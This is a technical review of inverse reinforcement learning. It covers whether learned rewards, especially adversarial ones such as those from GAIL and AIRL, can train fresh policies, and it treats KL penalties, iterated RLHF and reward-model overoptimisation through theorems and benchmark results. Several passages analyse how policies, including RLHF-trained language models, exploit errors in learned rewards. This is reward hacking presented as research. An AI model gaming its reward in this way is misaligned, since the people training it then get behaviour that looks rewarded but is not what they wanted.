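Good coverage is harder to get from demonstrations, because a competent expert avoids most of the mistakes that a fresh policy will try. Some recent IRL methods train no policy alongside the reward, and their guarantees rest on explicit assumptions about what the data covers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a bound on the recovered reward's error that grows with the errors in two estimates, the expert's log-probabilities and a value function. The bound assumes that the demonstrations sufficiently cover the states and actions of the reference policy used to select one of the many equivalent rewards.

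Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An expert who acts more randomly covers more states, but the expert's choices are weaker evidence of which action is better. Their method pools demonstrations from many agents with different rewards in the same environment and assumes that a few shared patterns, mixed in different proportions, explain all their choices. One agent's data can then fill gaps in another's. If every error compatible with the shared patterns would change a prediction somewhere in the pooled data, the method can recover an agent's reward even in states that agent never visited. Otherwise, some errors don't affect the training loss, and more data from the same places won't reveal them. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the shared patterns are real, as well as on the amount of data.

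### Penalties for straying from the data

A common remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy whose behaviour the data cover well. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies preference learning to a language model's responses and trains the model on the learned reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the original model.

Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist when the policy is trained with a penalty. Their positive result again needs data that cover every state-action pair, and a reference policy that is not already optimal for the penalised true objective. A small enough error then guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, though its regret may still be high. Their negative result concerns a deterministic policy that is the worst possible under the true reward. If the pairs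 it visits have a combined weight of at most ε/(1 + C) in the data, the distribution is unsafe for any regret limit strictly between 0 and 1. The constant C depends on the environment, the regret limit and the type and strength of the penalty, so a stronger penalty can make this condition harder to meet but not impossible. The theorem allows any continuous, non-negative penalty, including one for acting less randomly, so it also covers the entropy bonus common in IRL.

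A separate theorem for RLHF applies if every prompt has at least one bad response that the original model gives with sufficiently low probability. Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition, since they spread a tiny share of their probability over an enormous number of responses.

The corner example shows how a penalty can fail. Suppose a policy makes one choice, between the room and the corner, and the reference policy picks the corner with probability 0.001. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to the reference probability times exp(R̂/λ). It picks the corner with probability 0.89 at λ = 1 and 0.08 at λ = 2, so doubling the penalty mostly works. If the corner is ten times rarer and its learned reward ten times higher, the mean error is still 0.01, but the policy picks the corner almost every time at λ = 2 and about two-thirds of the time at λ = 10. As the corner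 gets rarer, the error that a fixed mean error permits there grows in proportion to its rarity, but the penalty for always choosing it grows only logarithmically.

These are worst-case results, and Fluri says that deep learning often does better than the worst case. How often training produces such extreme errors is an empirical question. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that KL penalties can work when large errors are very rare (light-tailed) and can fail when they are more common (heavy-tailed). It also reports that several open-source reward models looked consistent with light tails. But in small simulated environments, McKinney and colleagues found spurious high rewards outside the training data. A fresh policy in a retraining test also usually has no reference policy to stay close to, because the experimenter has set the co-trained policy aside.

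### Reward updates as a running correction

Continuing to update the reward corrects its mistakes, as in the one-state example, because a policy that exploits a mistake also produces the data needed to correct it. In maximum-entropy IRL, each update raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the policy and lowers it where the policy goes more often.

Suppose the expert never enters the corner and the current policy spends a share p of its time there. Suppose also that the reward has one adjustable number for the room and one for the corner, and that the step size is 1. Each update then adds p to the room's reward and subtracts p from the corner's, so the corner's lead of 9 shrinks by 2p. If p stays at 0.001, the lead lasts for 4,500 updates. If the policy spends half its time in the corner, the lead disappears after nine. The updates therefore correct fastest the mistakes that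 the policy exploits most. A discriminator has the same effect, because it learns to recognise visits to the corner as the policy's. So does preference learning, because the labeller sees clips from the corner and prefers clips from the room.

Once the reward is frozen, the fresh policy can spend all its time in the corner and the reward there stays at 10. Earlier corrections fix only the mistakes that the co-trained policy found, and they may not last. After that policy leaves the corner, few new samples come from there, and updates for other states can raise the corner's reward again through the network's shared weights.

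Maximum-entropy IRL, when run to completion, keeps its retraining guarantee despite the theorems on mismatch, because its loss includes the return of the best policy for the current reward. In the corner example, that policy collects about 1,000 and the expert collects 100, so the loss is about 900 before the entropy bonus, even though the mean error on the data is 0.01. A method that fully solves the inner RL problem therefore finds the corner before it outputs the reward.

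Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, ran an early comparison on a real robot. Their method learns a cost, the negative of a reward, and updates it using the same samples that improve the policy. In one task, the robot poured almonds into a cup at positions absent from the demonstrations. The policy succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time when the cost kept updating as the policy trained on the new position, but 34 per cent when they optimised a policy on a cost learned earlier. In an easier task, placing a dish in a rack, both approaches succeeded every time. In the pouring task, the updated cost had also received data from the new cup position, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training the cost and policy together. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills their learned costs tended to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one could keep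 the policy and discard the cost.

Standard RLHF trains the policy on a reward model that is never updated, so it lacks the correction from the start. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that even unlimited comparisons of the original model's responses may not solve this problem. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for those responses is generally not the best fit for the responses the policy gives later. The paper's method restores part of the correction without new labels by retraining the reward model between stages of RL, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. On a summarisation task with a small language model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as judged by a larger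 reward model instead of people.

The method also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent. About two-thirds of the full method's gain therefore came without any correction to the reward.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes simulations that repeated the whole cycle of reward learning and policy training. The policies exploited the reward model less with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the exploitation never disappeared.

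## Retraining on adversarial rewards in the same environment

In theory, adversarial training can end with a reward that fails to train a fresh policy, but the theory doesn't predict how often this happens. Ni et al. tested this in 2020, and Glazer et al. and Sapora et al. published more informative tests in 2024. All three groups trained fresh policies in the source environment, so changed physics cannot explain the failures they found. Each group also proposed a remedy, and the remedies that worked give some evidence about what had gone wrong.

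### Wrong rewards and slow rewards

A policy trained from scratch can score badly because the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or because the reward favours the right behaviour but gives so little guidance that RL takes too long or gets stuck. Sapora and colleagues therefore distinguish effective retraining, in which optimising the reward eventually produces behaviour like the expert's, from efficient retraining, which needs few environment steps. In a maze, a reward given only at the exit allows effective retraining, but the retraining may take a very long time.

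Potential-based shaping or longer training can help with a slow reward, but neither can repair a wrong one. Longer training also gives the fresh policy more time to exploit the wrong reward's errors.

A fresh policy's poor ground-truth score doesn't show whether the learned reward is wrong or RL failed to optimise it. Comparing the total learned reward the policy collects with the total for the expert's demonstrations can help. In the corner example, the fresh policy earned about 1,000 and the expert 100, so RL had worked and the learned reward was wrong. In the maze, a policy that never finds the exit earns 0 and the expert earns 1, so RL has not finished optimising the reward. The maze reward could still be wrong, since a better optimiser might find some undesirable behaviour that earns more than the expert's.

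Another check is to train for longer than usual. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this test on non-adversarial rewards that its method, PBRR, had corrected using feedback. New policies with different random seeds mostly did well on the repaired rewards, even with extended training. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, performance deteriorated when RL ran for many more steps than it had during reward learning. That reward would have passed a retraining test that stopped at the original length.

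### f-IRL and the stationary reward

Ni and colleagues proposed f-IRL because they considered adversarial rewards useless for training new policies. The method adjusts the parameters θ of a separate reward function r_θ until the policy trained on r_θ visits each state as often as the expert does. Any f-divergence can measure the mismatch in visit frequencies, including the KL divergence in either direction and the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

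The paper's main result is a formula for the gradient of this mismatch. Write u(s) for the ratio of the expert's visits to the policy's visits in state s, T for the length of a trajectory and α for the entropy weight. If the policy is soft-optimal for r_θ, the gradient is

(1/(αT)) × cov( Σ h(u(s_t)), Σ ∇r_θ(s_t) ).

Each sum is over the states in one trajectory, and the covariance is over trajectories from the current policy. Here h(u) = g(u) − u g′(u), where g is the convex function that defines the divergence. For example, h(u) = 1 − log u for the KL divergence from the policy to the expert.

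Because g is convex, h never rises as u rises. Trajectories through states the policy neglects therefore have a low total h. If increasing a parameter would raise the reward on those trajectories, the covariance is negative, and gradient descent increases the parameter. Once u is 1 everywhere, every trajectory has the same total h, so the covariance is zero and the updates stop.

The example with two actions shows the difference from a discriminator. Treat A and B as two places where a one-step trajectory can end, and let the expert choose A with probability 0.8. Suppose that both places start with the same reward and that α = 1, so the policy chooses each half the time. Then u is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The gradient for A's reward is

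0.5 × 0.5 × (h(1.6) − h(0.4)) = −0.25 × log 4,

or about −0.35, so gradient descent raises A's reward, and it lowers B's by the same amount. The updates stop when the policy chooses A with probability 0.8, which requires A's reward to exceed B's by log 4, or 1.39. This gap remains in the reward. A fresh policy trained on it with the same entropy weight again chooses A with probability 0.8, whereas an optimal discriminator at the same point would reward A and B equally.

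The formula assumes that the policy has reached the soft optimum for the current reward, as it does in a dual loop. If the policy hasn't, the computed gradient is only approximate.

To test the rewards, Ni and colleagues froze them and trained new policies from scratch with soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus. They divided each policy's ground-truth return by the expert's. Rewards from MaxEntIRL, a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, gave ratios of 0.93, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.79 on the four simulated robots. Policies trained on f-IRL's rewards came similarly close to the expert. They tested AIRL's reward only on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where the ratio was −0.03.

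The AIRL figure is weak evidence. Ni and colleagues used their own reimplementation of AIRL, and it performed poorly even for the policy trained alongside the reward. If that policy didn't imitate the expert well, we can infer little from a fresh policy's failure about the rewards learned when adversarial imitation succeeds. The test also covered only one robot and one adversarial method.

The positive results are more useful. MaxEntIRL did about as well as f-IRL with a different update rule, so f-IRL's new gradient formula can't be essential for retraining. In both methods, the reward is separate from any discriminator, and its updates shrink to zero as the policy comes to match the expert. These results support the argument for a stationary reward, but not the stronger claim that no adversarial reward can train a new policy.

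Ni and colleagues also reused rewards on an altered version of Ant, a four-legged robot. For that comparison, they took the GAIL and AIRL figures from Fu and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in the RL algorithm or the implementation could account for part of any gap.

### A fresh policy that learns the task but not the manner

The 2024 study by Glazer and colleagues avoids the main weakness of the AIRL comparison, because its co-trained policies succeeded. The experiments used Meta-world, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as closing a drawer or reaching past a wall. The experts followed the benchmark's reward for the task plus one of two simple "common-sense" rewards:

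−C_v × | distance the gripper moves in one step − 0.8 |

−C_n × | total size of the action − 3 |

The constants C_v and C_n set how much each matters. The size of an action is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Neither reward depends on the arm's task, and the second doesn't depend on the arm's surroundings, so both should be easy to reuse.

The method is based on AIRL, but it adds the known task reward to f inside the discriminator, so f only has to capture what the task reward leaves out. For the first experiment, Glazer and colleagues learned f from 60,000 expert trajectories on a single task with one fixed target, such as a set drawer position.

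The co-trained policy learned to move at the target speed, and in a separate run it learned the target action size. A fresh policy trained on f and the task reward learned neither, even on the same task with the same target. The main task was reaching past a wall, and results were similar for closing a drawer and pressing a button. Every policy completed its task, so the fresh policies failed only at the behaviour f was meant to produce.

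The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true common-sense reward. Shaping can lower the correlation without changing which policies are best, so this alone doesn't show that f was wrong. But slow optimisation is an unlikely explanation here. The true reward gives feedback at every step, and the arm can speed up or slow down almost anywhere, so an accurate copy should have been easy to optimise.

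The two training runs optimised slightly different rewards. While learning the reward, Glazer and colleagues multiplied f at each step by the task reward as a fraction of its maximum. This kept a randomly initialised f from disrupting the policy before it had learned the task. They trained the fresh policy on the plain sum of the two rewards. The difference might explain part of the shortfall, but fresh policies trained on the same plain sum did well when f was learned from more varied demonstrations.

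### Why more tasks help

When all demonstrations come from one task and one target, the expert's gripper passes through a narrow range of positions. A discriminator meant to learn about speed can also use position, or anything else that distinguishes the expert from the current policy. During co-training, reward updates limit how far the policy can exploit such a cue, but a new policy trained on the frozen reward might earn high reward by visiting the expert's positions at any speed.

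Glazer and colleagues removed these cues by sharing one f among the discriminators for several tasks, each with its own policy and known reward. Suppose the expert stays further left than the policy in one task and further right in another. A bonus for being on the left helps the first task's discriminator but hurts the second's by a similar amount. A bonus for the correct speed helps both, so training favours it.

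The kind of variety in the training data matters, because varying the targets within one task prepared f better for new targets than for other tasks. In an intermediate experiment, Glazer and colleagues trained f separately on each of five tasks, using five targets per task and 10,000 expert trajectories per target. On new targets for the task f had trained on, fresh policies reached 82 to 93 per cent of the target speed and 90 to 92 per cent of the target action size. On the other tasks, they reached 20 to 50 per cent of the target speed and 43 to 63 per cent of the target action size.

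Averaged over all pairs of different tasks, those lower figures are 33 per cent for speed and 56 per cent for action size, about what a policy achieves with no common-sense reward. In a later experiment, policies trained on the task reward alone reached 40 and 52 per cent. That experiment tested a different task, so the comparison is rough, but f seems to have had almost no effect outside its own task. This is striking for action size, which means the same thing in every task. Using five targets had removed cues tied to a particular target but not those tied to the task.

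The final experiment used six tasks with five targets each to learn f, then trained policies from scratch on a seventh task. The table gives the means.

| Policy on the unseen task | Action size (target 3) | Task success | Speed (target 0.8) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained on the true rewards | 2.95 | 100% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 1.57 | 100% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Multi-task AIRL | 1.30 | 63.5% | 0.11 | 67.5% |
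| Task reward plus the shared f | 2.75 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 98.9% |

The shared f closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the task-only policy and the expert for action size, and about 76 per cent for speed. On the unseen task, its correlation with the true common-sense reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. The multi-task AIRL baseline learned the whole reward for each task, without a separate task reward. It did worse than using no common-sense reward, even though it also received demonstrations from the test task.

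The remedy requires knowing the exact task reward for every task and having experts who share the rest of the reward. All the tasks used the same robot, observations and actions, and each common-sense reward depended on a single number. A rule such as handling delicate objects with care would be much harder to learn. Someone with demonstrations of only one task can't benefit from the method's main advantage.

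### Naive retraining on walking robots

Sapora and colleagues tested whole rewards instead of a component added to a known task reward. They used four simulated robots called Hopper (one-legged), Walker (two-legged), Ant and Humanoid. Each expert trained for 50 million environment steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The learner received the states, but not the actions, from 100 of the expert's trajectories.

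Sapora and colleagues started with GAIL and made several changes to stabilise training. They describe their code as the moment-matching version, which compares the discriminator's average score on expert and learner data instead of using a classification loss. They also penalised steep gradients in the discriminator and reduced the learning rates over time. Naive retraining failed even with these changes.

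Under the listed settings, the co-trained policy trained on each version of the reward for only about 20,000 environment steps. After each reward update, 2,048 parallel simulations ran for ten steps each, and the policy made one update. Over 2,441 rounds, this comes to about 50 million steps, which is equivalent to a full RL run and matches the expert's own training.

Naive retraining then used only the final reward. On Ant, the fresh policies ended with a negative return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they improved at first and then plateaued well below the expert. Each experiment used five random seeds. Sapora and colleagues suggest that these policies may be stuck in local optima that they would not leave however long they trained.

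A plateau of this kind could mean either that the fresh policy found the best behaviour under a wrong reward, or that it stopped where a correct reward gave too little guidance to continue. Sapora and colleagues made two separate changes to deal with these possibilities. A modified training procedure, IRL++, aims to learn a better reward, and a shaping term added afterwards makes that reward faster to optimise. EvIL combines the two.

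### Keeping poor behaviour in the training data

IRL++ stores the trajectories of every past policy in a buffer and trains the discriminator on all of them, whereas the usual procedure uses only the latest policy. In the two-action example, suppose the current policy matches the expert but the buffer also holds data from earlier, worse policies, so that A makes up 70 per cent of it overall. The optimal discriminator's log-odds for A then exceed those for B by

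log(0.8/0.7) − log(0.2/0.3) = 0.54,

which is more than enough to survive the error of 0.02 that reversed the ranking earlier. But the buffer becomes less useful as it fills up with good behaviour. Once A makes up 79 per cent of it, the gap falls to 0.06.

IRL++ counteracts this with random resets. It occasionally replaces the current policy with a randomly initialised one, less often as training goes on. The new policy makes early-training mistakes, so the discriminator has to learn to score the states where they happen. A policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward will visit many of the same states. Sapora and colleagues compare this schedule to starting with a dual loop and gradually changing to a primal one.

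IRL++ also trains five policies, each with its own discriminator, and rewards them all with the discriminators' average score. The policies visit different states, so the average gives useful feedback in more states. Averaging also reduces errors that only one discriminator makes, though not always by enough. In the corner example, if one discriminator gives the corner 10 and the other four correctly give it 0, the average is 2, which is still more than the room's reward of 1.

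Sapora and colleagues tested these components separately in an ablation on Ant. For each version, they also report the correlation between the learned and ground-truth rewards at the end of training, on the states the learner visited. "Agents" in the table is the number of policies trained together.

| Version | 1 agent | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Basic IRL with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
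| Basic IRL with a penalty on large rewards | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Basic IRL with the buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Basic IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method without the penalty | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Full method without the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full method with a larger reward network | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Full method without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets make the biggest difference. With five agents, they raise the correlation of basic IRL from 0.14 to 0.63. The full method reaches 0.67, but the standard errors are about 0.03 and 0.02, so this gain is uncertain. Removing resets from the full method lowers its correlation to 0.25. Using five agents instead of one helps every version. A larger network makes every version worse, so the basic method's low correlation was not caused by a network too small to represent the reward.

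This pattern fits the explanation that a discriminator forgets, or never learns, how to score the states an untrained policy visits. But the correlations are only indirect evidence, because they cover the states the learner visited during reward learning, whereas a retraining test depends on the states the fresh policy visits. Harmless shaping can also lower these correlations, as it can in Meta-world.

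The retraining runs give more direct support. With enough training, fresh policies did much better on the IRL++ reward than on the basic one. Sapora and colleagues had added no separate shaping term at this stage, so the gap probably arose partly because the basic reward was wrong, not just slow to learn from. But the improved coverage could also have made the IRL++ reward easier to follow from a poor starting point, and the comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

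Sapora and colleagues say that IRL++ needs few additional environment interactions, but training five policies instead of one still adds to the cost.

### Evolving a shaping term

Even with the IRL++ reward, retraining remained slow on some robots, including Walker and Ant. Shaping makes no difference in the imitation game, so further reward learning would not be expected to speed up retraining. Sapora and colleagues instead froze the reward and searched for a potential Φ that makes it faster to train on.

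They measure speed by the area under the learning curve, which is the sum of a policy's returns after each update. For example, if a run lasts 100 updates and its return jumps from 0 to 1 after update 20, the area is 80. If the jump comes after update 80, the area is 20. Both runs end with a return of 1, but the first reaches it 60 updates sooner.

A complete training run lies between the potential and the area it produces, so ordinary gradient methods are hard to apply. Sapora and colleagues use evolution strategies, which work as follows:

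1. Add random noise to the parameters of Φ to create 64 versions.
2. Train a new policy with each version, on the learned reward plus the shaping term.
3. Measure the area under each learning curve.
4. Move the parameters towards the versions with larger areas, and repeat.

They ran this for 300 generations, or 19,200 training runs for one shaping term. To save time, they stopped each run on Hopper and Walker after 20 per cent of normal training. On Ant and Humanoid, they doubled the length of the runs for the last 100 generations.

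The search uses the learned reward because the learner has no access to the ground truth, so it can't detect when that reward is wrong. If the reward overvalues some undesirable behaviour, an evolved potential could help a fresh policy find that behaviour sooner. On the last step of an episode, an extra term returns the potential Φ to its initial value, so the shaping adds up to zero over the episode and a policy can't increase its total reward by exploiting Φ.

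Adding the evolved term clearly improved on the unshaped reward for all four robots. The fresh policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points higher than policies trained on the basic IRL reward. Because the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, the improvement over IRL++ must come from easier optimisation. So at least part of the shortfall that remained after IRL++ was due to slow learning, some of which would have looked like permanent failure in a test with a fixed training budget.

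A more obvious choice for Φ is the expert's critic, a network that estimates how much reward the expert will collect from each state. Sapora and colleagues tried this as a baseline, although a learner wouldn't normally have the critic. It helped on Ant but slowed training on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suggest that the critic is accurate only in states that a skilled policy visits, whereas an untrained policy needs guidance in the states it visits early in training. An evolved potential has to be useful in those early states, because every run in the search starts with an untrained policy.

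EvIL also evolved shaping terms for the hand-designed ground-truth rewards. These sped up training too, so learned rewards are not the only ones that are slow to optimise. Anyone training an ordinary RL agent could therefore get part of EvIL's advantage. The searches were still improving after 300 generations, so the technique may be capable of larger gains than those reported.

### From the source environment to a changed one

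Sapora and colleagues then reused the rewards and shaping terms from the source environment in the two kinds of target described earlier. When 5 per cent of actions were random, IRL++ did better than behavioural cloning, and EvIL did better than both. The shaping term improved the final score as well as training speed.

The changes to the robots' bodies were a harder test. In Ant, for example, the experimenters drew the size of each limb segment independently from between 0.05 and 0.11 and varied the range of the joints. EvIL again did better than the unshaped reward and behavioural cloning. The cloned policies did markedly worse than they had with 5 per cent random actions, as one would expect, because they copied joint movements from a different body.

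The combined method therefore works outside its source environment, although this doesn't show how much of the original failure came from the reward and how much from slow training. The result is also stronger evidence about moderate changes than about new tasks, because the robots still had to move forward with the same number of legs, and the shaping term could rely on similar early mistakes.

Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that evolving EvIL's shaping term on a real robot would probably take more interaction than it saves. They intend users to learn the reward and the shaping term in a simulator and then retrain once in the real world, where each step is expensive or dangerous. Their target environments were also simulated, so they didn't test real-world retraining.

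### Later work

Recent papers on related methods mostly change how the reward is learned instead of repeating these experiments. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) mixes AIRL's discriminator loss with a supervised loss:

(1 − β) × adversarial loss + β × supervised loss.

The supervised part of the loss needs ground-truth rewards. When these are unavailable, as is usual in IRL, β is zero and the discriminator trains on the ordinary AIRL loss. The supervised part therefore doesn't help when people most need to learn a reward.

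*SR-Reward* (2025) drops the adversarial game and learns its reward from the demonstrations alone. The reward and the policy train at the same time, but the policy's performance doesn't affect the reward. The reward therefore doesn't become flat when imitation succeeds, but it also isn't corrected when the policy exploits a mistake in it, so it is still important to check how a fresh policy behaves when trained on it.

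*IR³* (2026) reports a more favourable retraining result for a language model, again with a non-adversarial method. It recovers a reward by contrastive learning and trains a policy on it. That policy scored 4.41 on the ground-truth reward, compared with 4.55 for the expert model and 2.15 for the baseline. Optimising the policy directly from the expert's outputs, without learning an explicit reward, did slightly better at 4.52. A recovered reward can therefore support good retraining, but this doesn't contradict the failures on robots, since both the setting and the learning method were different.

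*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), the closest follow-up to EvIL, replaces the neural-network reward with a short Python program. A language model writes candidate programs, and an evolutionary search keeps those that best separate expert states from others, as measured by AIRL's loss. PPO then trains an agent on the best program. The agent's trajectories are added to the examples of non-expert behaviour, which already include some from a random policy, and the search continues.

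Like the buffer in IRL++, this keeps examples of poor behaviour in the data. A short program also has less room than a neural network to store accidental details of the demonstrations. When an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote the programs, the trained policies reached 95 per cent of the return of PPO trained on the true reward in Hopper, 83 per cent in Walker, 98 per cent in Ant and 92 per cent in Humanoid. The GAIL and AIRL baselines scored higher than *GRACE* on Humanoid. But scores for those methods normally come from co-trained policies, so they aren't evidence that a new policy could learn from the frozen GAIL or AIRL reward.

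When a reward program separates the recorded states well but trains a poor policy, *GRACE* treats the reward as badly shaped. It shows the language model whole expert trajectories and asks for a reward that rises steadily along them. This may speed up training, but the new program doesn't have to differ from the old one only by a potential-based term, so it can also change which behaviour is best. The poor policy might equally have meant that the reward was wrong, and a reward that rises along the expert's path can still be too high in states off that path.

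## Retraining in a changed environment

Most of the adversarial rewards in the previous section failed even in the environment where they were learned, but the paper that introduced AIRL had already reported success on a harder test. Fu and colleagues froze a learned reward, changed the environment's dynamics and trained a new policy, which found a different way to do the task. This is the strongest early evidence that adversarial training can produce a reusable reward. The result depends on how AIRL builds the reward function, and the supporting theorem has conditions that many environments don't meet.

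### Why a reward should ignore actions

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with two buttons. In the source environment, the left button leads to a goal worth 1 and the right button leads to a dead end worth 0. One reward that fits an expert's behaviour gives 1 at the goal. Another gives 0 for pressing left and −1 for pressing right. These are the buttons' advantages, which measure how each compares with the best available choice. Both rewards train the same policy before any change to the environment. If an engineer swaps the wiring, the first reward trains a new policy to press right and reach the goal, but the second still trains it to press left, which now leads to the dead end.

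The second reward adds a shaping term to the first. The term's potential at each place is the best return available from there, which is 1 at the junction and the goal and 0 at the dead end. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because it uses the potential of the place the agent actually reaches. Once a network has stored the shaped reward as a number for each button, the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only while the buttons lead to the same places.

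AIRL therefore splits the function f inside its discriminator into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

At the optimum, f equals the advantage, which depends on the action. Since g takes only the current state as input, h has to account for the effects of actions through the next state s′. For deterministic environments in which the true reward depends only on the state, Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward and h recovers the optimal value function, each up to a constant. The experimenter then keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues also tested a version in which g takes the action as input too, which allows g to include the shaping.

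### The conditions of the theorem

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. Their main theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards depend only on the state, that the learned reward produces the optimal policy in the source environment, and that the source dynamics are "decomposable". Under these assumptions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so the two have the same optimal policy under any dynamics. They also prove the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics can depend only on the state.

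The proof starts from the fact that a learned reward with the right soft-optimal policy can differ from the true reward only by a shaping term, γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Because the learned reward can't depend on the action, the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. In a deterministic environment, all states reachable from s in one step must therefore have the same potential. Two states are linked if some state leads to both of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Decomposability means that every state is linked to every other, so Φ is constant and the shaping term only adds a constant to the reward.

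An example of what can go wrong otherwise is a robot on a chessboard that must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Every move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. Let Φ be 0 on white and 1 on black. The shaping then adds γ to the reward on every white square and subtracts 1 on every black square. This doesn't change the best policy in the source environment, where the robot always alternates colours. But in a target environment where the robot can stand still, it can stay on a white square and collect the extra γ at every step. If it could already stand still in the source environment, each square would lead both to itself and to its neighbours, which would link the colours and rule out this error.

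Random transitions weaken the theorem, because an action that can lead to several states determines only the average of their potentials. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to either end or stays put, each with probability one third, and it never leaves an end state. The middle state links all three, but if these probabilities are the same for every action, nothing about the reward can be inferred from the agent's behaviour.

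Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P holds the transition probabilities under the optimal policy and |S| is the number of states. Their derivation shows that a constant potential is one solution, but it doesn't rule out others. The chessboard meets their condition if the expert's moves eventually connect all the squares, but its reward is still ambiguous.

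Both arguments also assume that the learned reward is right in every state, including those that never appear in the training data.

### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward, held fixed. The policy from the state-only reward performed optimally, while the policy from the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

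The two larger experiments used simulated physics. In the first, a point moved through a small maze to a goal, and a wall forced it to go round on the left during reward learning and on the right during the test. In the second, a four-legged Ant robot learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both, they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy in the target environment with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. They did the same with the true reward, as an upper baseline. GAIL provides no reusable reward, so they ran its co-trained policy in the target environment without further training.

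Only retraining with AIRL's state-only reward consistently got the point to the goal in the altered maze. The state-action rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. GAIL's policy had an average return of −29.9 over five runs. GAN-GCL, an adversarial version of guided cost learning that scores whole trajectories, averaged about −40 with either kind of reward.

On the disabled ant, the state-only AIRL reward trained policies with an average return of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward. GAIL's policy scored −58.8 and GAN-GCL about −44. Policies trained on AIRL's state-action reward did not move forward. With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its two hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways, so the reward must have encoded more than the expert's gait.

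Fu and colleagues call the transferred behaviour optimal or near-optimal. That is generous for the ant, whose return of 130.3 is only 41 per cent of the return from the true reward. They say in an appendix that final rewards are hard to optimise from scratch, so some of the gap may come from slow learning.

Judging each method by the policy trained alongside its reward would have favoured the wrong methods. On the intact ant, this co-trained policy scored 1,359 with GAIL, 1,239 with state-action AIRL and 1,089 with state-only AIRL. On HalfCheetah, restricting the reward to states cut the co-trained policy's score from 1,840 to 892.

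### A reward that includes actions

The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, but rewards for simulated walking usually include a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward can't represent. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) found that without this penalty, policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved the disabled ant aggressively and sometimes flipped it over after a few steps.

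The EAIRL method lets the reward depend on actions. To limit unwanted shaping, it instead replaces AIRL's free function h with a learned estimate of empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state. To make this practical to estimate, a separate network learns to predict the action from the states before and after it. The policy also has an incentive to seek states with high empowerment, which should stop it from copying the demonstrations too narrowly and show the reward network more varied behaviour.

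Qureshi and colleagues repeated both of the AIRL paper's transfer tests with five random seeds each. The table shows their results beside the co-trained policies' scores on the intact ant, which come from a separate experiment. Qureshi and colleagues' scores for the true reward also differ from Fu and colleagues', so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

| Reward | Co-trained policy, intact ant | Fresh policy, disabled ant | Fresh policy, altered maze |
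|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (expert) | 935 | 433 | −4.98 |
| EAIRL, state-action | 641 | 348 | −7.01 |
| AIRL, state-action | 646 | 46 | −19.28 |
| AIRL, state-only | 271 | 176 | −8.07 |

On the disabled ant, state-only AIRL again reached 41 per cent of the true reward's score, replicating the original result well, and EAIRL reached 81 per cent. The co-trained policies from EAIRL and state-action AIRL scored almost the same on the intact ant, but on the disabled ant the policy trained on EAIRL's reward scored more than seven times as high as the one trained on state-action AIRL's. State-only AIRL did worst on the intact ant but came second on the disabled one.

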